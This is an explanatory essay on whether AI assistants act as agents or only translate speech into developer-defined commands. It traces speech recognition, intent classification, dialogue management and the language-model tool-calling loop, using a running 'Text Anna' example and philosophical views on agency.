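# Do AI assistants act, or only translate speech into commands their developers wrote?

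## What is the disagreement about?

A voice assistant is a program that takes a spoken request and answers it or carries it out. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are the best-known examples. For example, someone says to a phone, "Text Anna that I'll be ten minutes late", and a few seconds later Anna has the message.

There are two natural ways to describe what happened. The first is that the assistant understood that the speaker wanted Anna to know about a delay, and told her. The second is that a program turned the sound into text, picked "send a message" as the closest match from a list of commands, copied "Anna" and "I'll be ten minutes late" into two blanks, and ran a function that a programmer had written long before. Both descriptions fit the event, so two people can agree about how the code works and still prefer different descriptions.

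The choice still affects who is held responsible for what an assistant does. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, concludes that language models cannot bear blame, and that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), worry that if the public comes to believe otherwise, companies can use talk of software "agents" to shift blame for a product onto the product itself. Texting the wrong Anna is a small mistake, but the same issue comes up when an assistant pays a bill or cancels an appointment.

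### Two layers and a list of actions

An AI assistant can be divided into two layers. The interpretation layer consists of learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. These models turn speech into text, and text into a guess at what the speaker wants. The execution layer is the developer-written code that then carries out the request.

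Alexa shows the split well. *Adaptive and Gamified Learning Paths with Polyglot and .NET Interactive* (2023) describes how it processes a request. After the wake word, the device sends the recording to Amazon's servers, where learned models route the request to a handler, a function that a developer registered in advance for that type of request. The handler works out a response, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Routing belongs to the interpretation layer and the handler to the execution layer. *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of children and smart speakers, also lists dialogue management alongside speech recognition and language understanding. This component keeps track of the conversation and selects the next step. It can belong to either layer, depending on whether developers write its rules or train it.

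*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a guess starts to have consequences. Before it, the system can still revise its guesses about the words, the speaker's aim, or whether the speaker was addressing the device. After it, a guess has become stored information, a plan, or a request ready to run. If someone says "Text Anna, no, Hannah", a correction that arrives before the boundary prevents the mistake, but if it arrives later, Anna may already be reading the message.

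Xu and colleagues also distinguish several events that the word "sent" covers: the assistant chooses the messaging function, the function runs, the message reaches Anna's phone, and Anna learns about the delay, which was the point of the request. Each of these can happen without the next. Older assistants consisted of separate modules, so an engineer could usually find the one that had made a given decision. In newer designs, the parts interact more closely, often without such clear boundaries, so the responsible part is harder to find.

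A system's action space is everything it can do. For the classic assistants, this is a set of predefined commands. *Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work* (2022) gives the example "send text message". The interpretation layer can be very flexible even when the action space is small. If no developer has written a function for cancelling a train ticket, the assistant can't cancel one, however the user phrases the request. The company Semantic Machines described the resulting gap between promise and use in ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers. Natural language could in principle serve as a scripting language for the whole computer, but most people at the time used their assistants for reminders and timers, if at all.

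People sometimes call the language side of an assistant "fuzzy", meaning that it tolerates variation. "Text Anna that I'll be ten minutes late", "message Anna, running ten behind" and a mumbled version of either over traffic noise can all produce the same command. This sense of the word is unrelated to fuzzy logic, which grew out of work by Lotfi Zadeh in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* entry, fuzzy logic gives vague statements such as "Petr is tall" degrees of truth between 0 (totally false) and 1 (totally true).

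The distinction matters because speech software also produces numbers between 0 and 1, and these are usually probabilities. In fuzzy logic, the degrees of truth of the parts determine the degree of truth of the whole. If "Carles is tall" is true to degree 0.8 and "Carles is rich" to degree 0.6, one common rule makes "Carles is tall and rich" true to degree 0.6, the smaller of the two. Probabilities do not combine this way, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. Two events with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 may occur together with any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how they are related. So a score of 0.8 for "Anna" means that the speaker probably said "Anna" but may have said "Hannah", not that the spoken word was "Anna" to degree 0.8.

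### A request that takes several steps

"Text Anna" is an easy case because the speaker supplies the person, the message and the means. "Tell whoever I'm meeting next that I'll be late" is harder. To carry it out, something has to open the calendar, find the next meeting, work out who else is in it, look up their contact details, choose between a text and an email, write the message and send it. Most of these steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

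A developer could foresee the request and write one function that performs all the steps in a fixed order. The assistant would still be conventional, because it would match the request to an entry on a list and the developer's code would determine everything after that. In a model-driven assistant, a language model chooses the steps one after another by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out. The speaker may notice no difference until something unusual happens, such as when the next meeting has eleven attendees or is a dentist appointment.

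*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to distinguish a tool from an assistant. A user asks for a restaurant table that evening. The assistant asks about cuisine, place and time, checks the calendar for clashes, searches the web, offers options, and then fills in and submits the restaurant's booking form. Translators, calculators and compilers, by contrast, perform their tasks in a predetermined way. By this test, a system that handles the calendar request with a single fixed function looks like a tool, while a language model that chooses its steps looks like what Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues call an agent.

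### Understanding, agency and permission

People who argue about AI assistants tend to conflate three questions: whether the system understands the request, whether it is an agent, and how much it is allowed to do without asking.

Many philosophers of action hold that acting means doing something for a reason, and having reasons seems to require some understanding. On this view, agency and understanding look inseparable. Wong describes this link in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), but also notes that some theorists count very simple creatures, including certain single-celled organisms, as agents in a primitive sense. Few people would say that a single cell understands anything. If these theorists are right, a system could act without understanding.

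It is less clear whether intelligence can also exist without agency. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran has suggested that current AI is an example of this. His view is recorded in Facal (2026), *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held in May 2026. Wong is not persuaded that abstraction and reasoning are possible without agency, since in humans they involve some sort of mental action. Wong also finds it odd that AI researchers hesitate to say that machines understand but hardly hesitate to call them agents. The cause may be a historical accident. John Searle's Chinese Room, a famous 1980 thought experiment against the idea that a computer understands language by manipulating symbols, made people careful with the word "understand" in particular.

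Whether an assistant needs permission is a different kind of question, because a setting can decide it. The same software might ask "Shall I send this to Priya?" or just send it, depending on one setting, and changing that setting wouldn't add understanding. A backup program isn't an agent just because it runs every night without asking anyone, and a junior clerk is still an agent even if someone must countersign every letter. Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to have "bounded autonomy", meaning freedom to plan and carry out steps within the user's goals but not to pursue goals of their own.

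The word "autonomy" can confuse this debate because it has a second technical meaning. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest and goes through the plugging motions even if someone has taken the ball away. By this definition, an assistant could send messages all day without asking permission and still have very little autonomy, if every step came from its developers' assumptions. Timaite and Castelle report that Mitchell and colleagues (2025) deliberately separated autonomy from agency to discuss control over AI systems without first settling whether such systems intend anything.

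### Two senses of "agent"

Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent". *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that one can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A program qualifies because it receives keystrokes, files and network data, and acts by displaying, writing and sending information. Siri is therefore an agent, and so is an imaginary vacuum cleaner that sucks when its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Russell and Norvig accept that one could even treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but they say this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

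The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry mentions a very broad sense of agency, in which any cause can be said to act on what it affects, and then sets it aside. Philosophers usually use the word in a much narrower sense, in which an agent can perform intentional actions. On the standard view, such actions are closely connected with acting for reasons. Philosophers disagree about exactly what this more demanding sense requires, and some accept simpler kinds of agency that need no beliefs or desires.

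The two senses of "agent" do not divide neatly by discipline. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two computer scientists, described in *A Stronger Notion of Agency* (1994) how some AI researchers reserve the word for systems that their designers conceive or build in terms of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Gabriel and colleagues, several of them philosophers, call assistants agents but add that they do not mean agents in the way humans are. They do not claim that assistants have psychological states, though they leave open that ascribing such states may help to predict what assistants do.

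Wong objects that Russell and Norvig's textbook starts from the "entirely undefended premise" that AI systems are agents. The objection has force only if the premise uses "agent" in the demanding sense. If "agent" is a tool for analysis, it needs no more defence than a choice of units. One would, however, need to defend the step from "this program is an agent", in the textbook sense, to "this program decided to tell Anna", in the sense in which a friend might decide to. Facal reports that people make this step without noticing it in public discussion, and sometimes in scientific discussion too.

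### Who holds what

Once the demanding sense is fixed, a real disagreement remains. On the deflationary reading, an assistant is a flexible way of giving commands to a machine, and words like "understood" and "decided" are a convenience. Wong describes sceptics who think saying that AI does things is like saying that detergent cleans stains or volcanoes destroy villages. Keshet offers an argument for this position. A language model maps inputs to probabilities over possible outputs, and its outputs are about something only because people read them that way, which philosophers call derived intentionality. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning, but it has not made a mistake about the weather. Similarly, on this view, an assistant that texts the wrong Anna would hold no false belief about who Anna is.

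Keshet is concerned with moral responsibility, which requires a rich kind of agency, with commitments that the agent recognises as its own. Language models might lack this and still act in some weaker sense. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, goes further. According to Facal, Hattiangadi argued at the IVADO symposium that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense, because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It finds no strong evidence so far that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them.

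The philosopher Christian List defends the agency reading in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He takes beliefs to be representations of how things are and desires to be representations of a state to bring about, and argues that on these definitions there are good reasons to see many AI systems as agents. List answers the objection that such systems are "just mechanistic devices" by arguing that a system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A person is also a mass of neurons exchanging signals, but that doesn't mean people never vote or keep promises.

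On this view, the fact that a function ran does not by itself show that the assistant did not act, any more than the firing of neurons shows that a person did not. But List also requires the higher-level description to explain things that the lower-level one leaves obscure. It seems to add little for "Text Anna" on a conventional assistant, because someone who knows the list of commands and the function behind each one can already explain nearly everything the assistant does after it has interpreted the words. The calendar request is a better candidate when a language model handles it, because "it was trying to find out who the next meeting was with" may well be the shortest accurate explanation of why the model opened the calendar.

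Others, including several speakers in Facal's report, treat agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety at HEC Montréal, named goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct impact on the world and flexible behaviour as signs of agency. A conventional assistant would score low on planning but have some direct impact. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, prefers distinct levels to a single scale. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on those states and revise them. Sebo would ask which of these capacities matters for the problem at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

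Timaite and Castelle think that talking about degrees of agency makes things worse. They see agency as a status that people grant to one another and sometimes to machines, rather than a property that a system contains in some amount, so they think the useful question is when and why people grant it. They are probably right that whether people will call a phone an agent depends on the setting and on who benefits from the label. But some differences between assistants do not depend on anyone's attitude. For example, when the next meeting turns out to have eleven people in it, either a developer wrote down in advance what should happen, or a model works it out on the spot.

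## How does a conventional voice assistant turn speech into an action?

A conventional voice assistant interprets speech through a series of estimates, most of them made by trained models, and developers' code does the rest. We can distinguish what a model learned from what a person wrote at each stage of handling a request such as "Text Anna that I'll be ten minutes late".

Commercial assistants are hard to inspect from outside. For *Open, Sesame! Introducing Access Control to Voice Services*, Woszczyk, Lee and Demetriou (2021) collected 11,000 "skills", Alexa's equivalent of apps. They couldn't see the skills' code, which sits in the cloud, so they had to work out by hand which function each example phrase would trigger. Snips, a voice platform from a Paris company of the same name, is better documented. It ran entirely on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer.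 *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes its design and reports measurements of its accuracy. The figures below for Snips are measurements, while those for Anna's message are invented for illustration.

### From sound to words

The microphone is always on, but the assistant responds only after it detects a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A small learned model scores how closely each stretch of sound resembles the wake word, and the device wakes when the score passes a threshold. Developers choose the word and the threshold. With a lower threshold, the owner has to repeat the word less often, but the television wakes the device more often. Alexa and Google Home then send the command to the cloud, while Snips kept its speech recogniser on the device, so no recordings left the house.

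The recogniser has to find the most probable string of words given the audio. If A is the audio and W is a candidate string, it looks for

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid A) = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The second form comes from Bayes' theorem. It omits the theorem's division by P(A), the probability of the audio, because P(A) is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect which one has the highest probability. The acoustic model estimates P(A | W), the probability of this audio if the speaker had said W, and the language model estimates P(W), the probability that someone would say W. These older language models are far smaller than those behind chatbots, and many only count how often short sequences of words occur.

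Here are three competing transcripts, with invented scores on a relative scale:

| Transcript | Fit to the sound | Prior plausibility | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text Anna that I'll be ten minutes late | 5 | 9 | 45 | 0.90 |
| text Hannah that I'll be ten minutes late | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| text Anna that aisle be ten minutes late | 5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | under 0.01 |

"Hannah" matches the sound better, but the language model changes the result to "Anna" because the speaker in this example texts Anna much more often. "I'll" and "aisle" sound the same, so only the language model can distinguish them.

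The Snips acoustic model was a neural network trained on hundreds to thousands of hours of transcribed speech. Every 10 milliseconds, the system took a 25-millisecond slice of audio, and the network estimated which speech sounds the slice might contain. The company did not collect its customers' recordings, so its engineers simulated thousands of virtual rooms and "re-recorded" clean speech in them to imitate real homes. They chose a network small enough for a Raspberry Pi, which made it less accurate. With a general vocabulary, it got 7.6% of words wrong on clean recordings of people reading books aloud and 19.6% on harder ones, while a larger reference system got 4.8% and 11.5% wrong.

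Snips made up for much of this by limiting the language model to requests that the particular assistant could act on. The model was trained on example requests for that assistant's functions. Software replaced the details with placeholders, turning "Play some music by The Rolling Stones" into "Play some music by ARTIST", learned the word patterns, and then put the full list of artists back in. An assistant for phone calls could load its owner's contacts in the same way. The developer's list of functions therefore affected even which words the recogniser could produce. If someone used a word outside the vocabulary, the recogniser tended to substitute a similar-sounding word that was in it.

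To limit the damage from misrecognised words, Snips gave each recognised word a probability and replaced any word below a set threshold with a marker for "unknown". The command "kindly turn on the kitchen lights" still works without "kindly", but without "kitchen" it no longer specifies which lights to turn on.

### From words to a record

The assistant then matches the words to an intent. Snips first tried patterns such as "set the (kitchen|hall|bedroom) lights to (blue|yellow|red)", which it generated from the developer's example requests. If the words fitted a pattern exactly, Snips took the intent and the slots from that pattern without using a statistical model. It used a trained classifier only if no pattern fitted.

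The classifier was a logistic regression. It computes a score z for each intent by adding up learned weights for features of the sentence, such as the presence of the word "text". It then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For Anna's message, the result might be 0.93 for "send a message", 0.04 for "set a reminder", 0.02 for "make a call" and 0.01 for everything else. The weights come from training, but a developer wrote the list of intents. Because the formula divides by the total, the probabilities for the listed intents always add up to 1, whatever the person said.

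A second model fills the slots by tagging each word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, an appendix to their textbook on language processing, describe the usual scheme. B marks the beginning of a slot, I marks a word inside it, and O marks a word outside every slot:

| Text | Anna | that | I'll | be | ten | minutes | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-recipient | O | B-message | I-message | I-message | I-message | I-message |

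The tags depend on the intent. "Ten minutes" is part of the message here, but in "set a timer for ten minutes" it would fill a slot. Snips trained a separate tagger for each intent, so if it got the intent wrong, it also looked for the wrong slots. When the engineers gave the tagger lists of known values, such as city names, it learned to tag everything on the list and discard everything else. They fixed this by randomly hiding clues during training, so the tagger had to rely on the surrounding words as well.

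Ordinary code then puts some values into a standard form, for example by turning "tomorrow evening" into a date and time. The result is a structured record:

```
{
  "intent": "SendMessage",
  "probability": 0.93,
  "slots": {
    "recipient": "Anna",
    "message": "I'll be ten minutes late"
  }
}
```

The handler will receive only this record, which doesn't include the sound of the voice or the rejected guesses, such as "Hannah".

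Even the parts of this stage that learned from data learned categories that people had defined. Snips paid crowd workers to write requests that matched a given intent. For example, a worker who received the intent "The user wants to switch the lights on" and the room "bedroom" might write "I want lights in the bedroom right now!" At least two of three other workers then had to approve the sentence. Increasing the number of examples per intent from 10 to 500 raised the average slot-filling score by 32 percentage points and doubled the score for weather questions, from 0.44 to 0.88.

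These scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the system's detections are right) with recall (how many of the real cases it detects). A perfect score is 1. Coucke and colleagues tested the whole chain, from speech to record, on two assistants. The first, which controlled lights and had six intents, scored between 0.86 and 0.92 on recognising the intent from speech, and between 0.92 and 0.99 when given the correct text. The second, which answered weather questions and had four intents, scored 0.93 to 0.96 from speech and at least 0.99 from text. It did worse on dates and times, scoring about 0.8 from speech.

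The lights assistant missed about one in five spoken requests to switch the lights off. Coucke and colleagues call the effect of speech recognition modest, but users might disagree. The test was also made easier by the fact that every room, colour and city in it had appeared in the training data. In Snips's own comparison from June 2017, with 2,000 training queries, its system scored 0.93 on slots, level with Microsoft's tool, while Amazon's Alexa tool scored 0.64.

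### From a record to a sent message

Before running anything, the assistant has to check whether the record is reliable enough. Snips could give a whole sentence a confidence score by taking the geometric mean of its word probabilities, but this score can be misleading for a text message. If the recogniser gives the recipient's name, "Anna", a probability of only 0.5 and each of the other seven words 0.99, the sentence still scores 0.91, even though the name is as likely to be wrong as right. A careful developer would check the recipient separately.

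Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three confidence thresholds. Below the lowest, the system rejects the request ("I'm sorry, I didn't understand that"). Between the lowest and the middle threshold, it explicitly asks the user for confirmation. Between the middle and the highest, it confirms in passing, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" Above the highest, it doesn't confirm.

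The right thresholds depend on how bad a mistake would be, which a developer has to decide. Suppose the developer judges that texting the wrong person is twenty times as bad as having to answer an extra question. The assistant should then ask whenever the chance of error is above one in twenty, meaning confidence is below 0.95. A model gave "Anna" a confidence of 0.90, so the assistant should ask "Send this to Anna?"

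The dialogue manager chooses the next step using a record of which slots are full and what the user has just done (answered, asked or corrected something). Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then looked up the answer or performed the action, and reported back. If the user says only "Text Anna", the message slot is empty, and the assistant asks the question that a developer attached to it, perhaps "What do you want to say?" Corrections are harder to recognise than normal speech because people tend to speak louder and exaggerate the sounds when they correct a machine ("I said BAL-TI-MORE, not Boston").

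After the user confirms, the handler runs. It might look up "Anna" in the contacts, ask "Which Anna?" if it finds two, choose her mobile number over her landline, pass the number and the text to the phone's messaging service, and return either success or an error. None of this needs a learned model. A developer decided, perhaps years earlier, what should happen if a contact has no mobile number. The handler can go wrong in cases the developer didn't anticipate. Unless someone wrote a rule for changing the pronouns, "Text Anna that she left her keys here" produces the message "she left her keys here" instead of "you left your keys here".

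The reply is usually a template as well, such as "I've texted" followed by the recipient's name. A developer wrote the template, including the word "I", and a learned speech synthesiser makes it sound natural. More sophisticated systems learn their phrasing from example sentences that contain placeholders, then fill in the real names.

### What an Alexa developer supplies

Amazon provides the wake word, the speech recogniser and the tools for training the language models. The developer of a skill supplies a name users can call it by, a list of intents with their slots, sample utterances for each intent, and the handler code.

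For example, a developer might create a skill called "Running Late" with a single intent, NotifyLate, which has slots for a person and a number of minutes. The sample utterances might include "tell {person} I'll be {minutes} minutes late" and "let {person} know I'm running {minutes} minutes behind", where the braces mark the slots. Amazon's software trains a model on these so that it can also match wordings the developer did not list. When someone says "Alexa, ask Running Late to tell Anna I'll be ten minutes late", the handler receives the name of the intent and the two values. The developer decides what the handler does with them. It could text Anna, email her, or reply "Done" without doing anything.

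For household devices, Amazon also sets the list of possible actions. It defines standard interfaces for functions such as dimming a light or setting a thermostat, and a lamp manufacturer writes the code that dims its lamp. When Woszczyk and colleagues did their study, Amazon's documentation listed 10 interfaces with a total of 52 capabilities.

### From GUS to Siri

This design is much older than smart speakers. In 1977 Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center published GUS, the Genial Understander System. It acted as a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. Its central data structure was the frame, a form with slots for details such as the destination, the date and the departure time. Each slot accepted only a certain type of value and could have a question attached.

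An even simpler program would go through its questions in a fixed order and ignore anything that was not a direct answer. Frames are more flexible because one sentence can fill several slots, or a different slot from the one in the question. In one recorded conversation, the client answered GUS's question about departure time with an arrival time, "I must be in San Diego before 10 am", and GUS offered a flight that landed at 9:15.

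GUS interpreted sentences with handwritten rules. Later systems replaced most of those rules with trained models but kept the frame. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the design dominated industry for more than 30 years and began spreading to phones around 2010 with assistants such as Siri. In the Stanford lecture *Dialog system design*, Maas (2022) still called the design the industrial state of the art and said that Alexa "roughly follows GUS architecture".

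The original Siri, before Apple rebuilt it around language models, grew out of a related idea, the active ontology. *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer, 2007) presented a toolkit for building assistants. Adam Cheyer later co-founded the company Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. An ontology is a formal description of the things in a domain and the relations between them. For example, a meeting has attendees, a topic, a place and a time. In an active ontology, each of these concepts also has rules that run when words come in.

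The example assistant scheduled meetings by instant message and email. Its concepts formed a tree, and the lowest ones rated incoming words. The rule for topics was that the word after "about" is probably the topic. Each concept passed its findings and ratings upwards until the top of the tree held a complete command. Developers marked some details as mandatory. If the location was mandatory and someone typed "schedule a meeting with john doe", the assistant asked for the location. The tree also stored earlier input, so the user could add "tomorrow morning in room 302" later.

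One part of the toolkit, called a "broker", chose service providers at run time. A request named only the type of service, such as notifying someone, and the broker picked a provider according to availability, cost or the user's preferences. If several providers could send an email, the broker tried them one at a time until one succeeded, so that the message went out only once. When the assistant needed information, the broker could query several providers at once and pool their answers. The toolkit's users could not have predicted every choice, but the broker followed rules that developers had written, so choosing between options at run time is not enough to make an assistant model-driven.

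### Requests outside the list

A conventional assistant can fail on an unsupported request in two ways. It can report that it has no suitable function or, worse, misclassify the request as a supported one and run the wrong handler. The classifier is prone to this error because its probabilities have to add up to 1 over the known intents. If a request shares its most telling words with one of them, that intent can get a high probability even though it is wrong.

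Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They collected 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from banking to cooking, and 1,200 unsupported requests that fitted none of them. The unsupported requests resembled the supported ones in style and often in subject. "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" was supported, but "create a contact labeled mom" was not. Even people found the boundary hard to keep track of, and only about 69% of the requests crowd workers wrote from prompts designed to produce unsupported requests were unsupported.

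The researchers tried several ways of catching unsupported requests. They trained the classifier on an extra, 151st category for everything else, rejected any request whose top probability fell below a threshold, or used one classifier to filter out unsupported requests and another to sort the rest. With either of the first two methods, the most accurate model, Google's BERT, assigned about 96% or more of supported requests to the right intent. But with the extra category and 100 examples of unsupported requests, it caught only 40% of the unsupported requests in the test. The best result for any system was 66%, from the open-source toolkit Rasa with 250 such examples. Larson and colleagues cared more about these misses than about false alarms, because after a false alarm the assistant only asks the user to try again.

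Seven years later, in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested newer systems on the same dataset. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the labelled examples and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic language model that received only instructions and the list of intents.

| System | Supported requests classified correctly | Unsupported requests caught |
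|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra category, 100 examples (2019) | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, threshold (2019) | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, extra category, 250 examples (2019) | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra category, 250 examples (2019) | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset (2026) | 96.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training examples (2026) | 89.2% | 85.6% |

Older types of trained classifier have hardly improved. The language model caught far more unsupported requests but made more mistakes on supported ones.

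The difference was larger when the list of intents changed. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two imaginary apps with 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because a classifier cannot output a label it wasn't trained on. The language model scored about 94% on both when given the relevant list. In a test on only 120 synthesised sentences, hiss as loud as the speech made the recogniser get 29% of words wrong. The language model still identified 92.5% of intents, compared with 80% for a simple word-counting classifier.

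The older method can still be more accurate and faster. On a benchmark of flight enquiries with plenty of training data, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and the language model 84.1%. RoBERTa also answered in about 2 milliseconds, while the language model typically took about a second. The language model's advantage on unsupported requests may not hold everywhere. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found that language models spotted such requests better when the list of intents was shorter, and argued that long lists reduce their performance more than that of smaller models. That work used conversations between several people, which are harder to classify than single commands, so the two results do not directly conflict.

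Better detection turns a wrong action into an honest refusal, but it does not enlarge the action space.

### Dialogue managers that learned what to do next

In the systems described so far, learned components interpret speech and developers decide what to do about it. Some dialogue managers are exceptions. From around 2000, researchers at AT&T, Bell Laboratories and elsewhere used reinforcement learning to train the policy that selects the next step. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward.

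*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) describes NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. It needed an activity, a place and a time of day. The designers fixed the obvious steps in advance and left two kinds of decision to be settled. The program could ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a restrictive one ("Please say the name of the town or city that you are interested in"). After hearing an answer, it could confirm it or move on. These choices arose in 42 situations, each with two options, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

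During training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls while NJFun chose between the two options at random. A call earned a reward of 1 if the program ended up searching its database for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. From these calls, the researchers estimated how likely each option was to lead from one situation to another. They could then calculate the value Q of taking action a in situation s:

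$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here R is the immediate reward, and the sum is the average value of the situations s′ that may follow, assuming the program chooses as well as possible from then on. The learned policy takes the action with the higher Q in each situation.

The result was sensible and more detailed than most designers would have made it. NJFun learned to begin with an open question and ask more restrictive ones if that failed. It mostly confirmed answers when recognition confidence was low, with different cut-offs for the activity, the place and the time. In tests with 21 other employees, successful calls rose from 52% to 64%. This gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), though the gain on a measure that gave partial credit was significant. Callers' ratings hardly changed. Callers seem to have benefited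 once they had some practice. Success rose from 46% to 69% from the third task onwards but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two tasks, a drop that may be due to chance.

Later systems also kept a "belief state", a probability for each possible situation, instead of committing to the best guess about what the user had said. In the invented example, the recipient is Anna with probability 0.90 and Hannah with probability 0.10. The assistant asks "Send this to Anna?" and recognizes the reply as "yes". If it recognizes yes and no correctly 95% of the time, the probability of Anna rises to (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05), or about 0.994. A learned policy can then determine whether that is high enough to send the message.

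These systems do not meet the strict definition of a conventional assistant, since developer code did not decide every step after interpretation. No one at AT&T wrote the rule for when NJFun should double-check the name of a town, but people did write both options, the description of each situation and the reward. *Addressing Objects and Their Relations* (2019), a paper on such dialogue systems, notes that a learned policy can acquire only behaviour that the dialogue model defines, so NJFun could learn a better way to ask callers which town they wanted, but not to book them a table at the winery.

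## What changes when a language model chooses the steps?

AT&T's NJFun learned which of two prepared options to use in each situation, whereas a language model running an assistant can, at every step, call any of its tools, fill in the details itself, or stop and reply. Gabriel and colleagues include this freedom in their definition of an advanced AI assistant, an agent whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. They use "agent" only in the broad textbook sense, so the definition doesn't settle whether an assistant is an agent in a stricter sense.

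### The tool-calling loop

A language model only produces text, so it can't open a calendar or send a message by itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does this in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the user's request, the developer's instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a short description and a schema, which specifies the inputs the tool needs and their format.
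2. The model writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The harness checks the call. It rejects calls to tools that don't exist and calls with missing or malformed inputs. It may also check permissions or ask the user to confirm.
4. If the call passes, the harness runs the function behind the tool. A developer wrote this function, just as a developer wrote the handlers of a conventional assistant.
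5. The harness adds the result, or an error message, to the text the model has already received, and the model continues from step 2.

The loop ends when the model writes a reply instead of a call, or when it reaches a limit that the developer set. A simplified entry for a messaging tool might look like this:

```
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "description": "Sends a text or an email to one contact.",
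  "inputs": {
    "contact": "an entry from the address book, required",
    "channel": "text or email, required",
    "body": "the words to send, required"
  }
}
```

A single tool call looks much like the record that a conventional assistant passes to its handler. In a guide to testing voice agents, OpenAI gives the example of a caller who asks for a restaurant table for Maya on August 7, immediately changes the date to August 6, and adds that it's for two people at 7 p.m. The correct call names the reservation tool and fills in the name, corrected date, time and number of guests, which is equivalent to one intent with four slots. A conventional assistant would then run the handler and report back, whereas in the loop the result returns to the model, which chooses the next step.

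### One message, four calls

Suppose it is 13:40, and someone says "Tell whoever I'm meeting next that I'll be late" to an assistant with three tools. One reads the calendar, one searches the address book, and one sends a text or an email. The developer has set the harness to ask the user before it sends anything. The calls might go like this:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Calendar: next entry after 13:40 | "Focus time", 14:00, no guests |
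| Calendar: next entry after 14:00 | "Budget review", 14:30, one guest, Priya Nair |
| Address book: "Priya Nair" | One match, with a mobile number and a work email address |
| Message: text to Priya Nair, "Sorry, I'll be late for our 14:30 budget review" | The harness asks the user, who agrees, and the message goes out |

The model then tells the user that Priya knows about the delay, or, if it is more careful, that it has texted her.

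Developers wrote the three functions and the rule about asking first. Nobody wrote an instruction to read the calendar before the address book, to skip an entry without guests, to prefer a text when the meeting is less than an hour away, or to mention the budget review. The sequence of calls didn't exist before the request. The model produced each call from the text so far, and it checked the calendar a second time only because the first entry had no guests.

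Different results would lead to different sequences. If the budget review had eleven guests, the model might write to all of them, write only to the organiser, or ask the user. If the address book had no Priya Nair, the model would receive an error message and might search for "Priya" or look for an email address in the calendar invitation. If the next entry were a dentist appointment, the calendar might contain the clinic's phone number, but none of the three tools makes phone calls. The model could read the number out, or it could make the poor choice of texting the clinic's landline.

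A developer can see what a fixed function will do with eleven guests by reading it, but has to run a model to find out what it will do, and the model may act differently the next time. OpenAI therefore advises developers to run each test scenario several times.

### Where the loop came from

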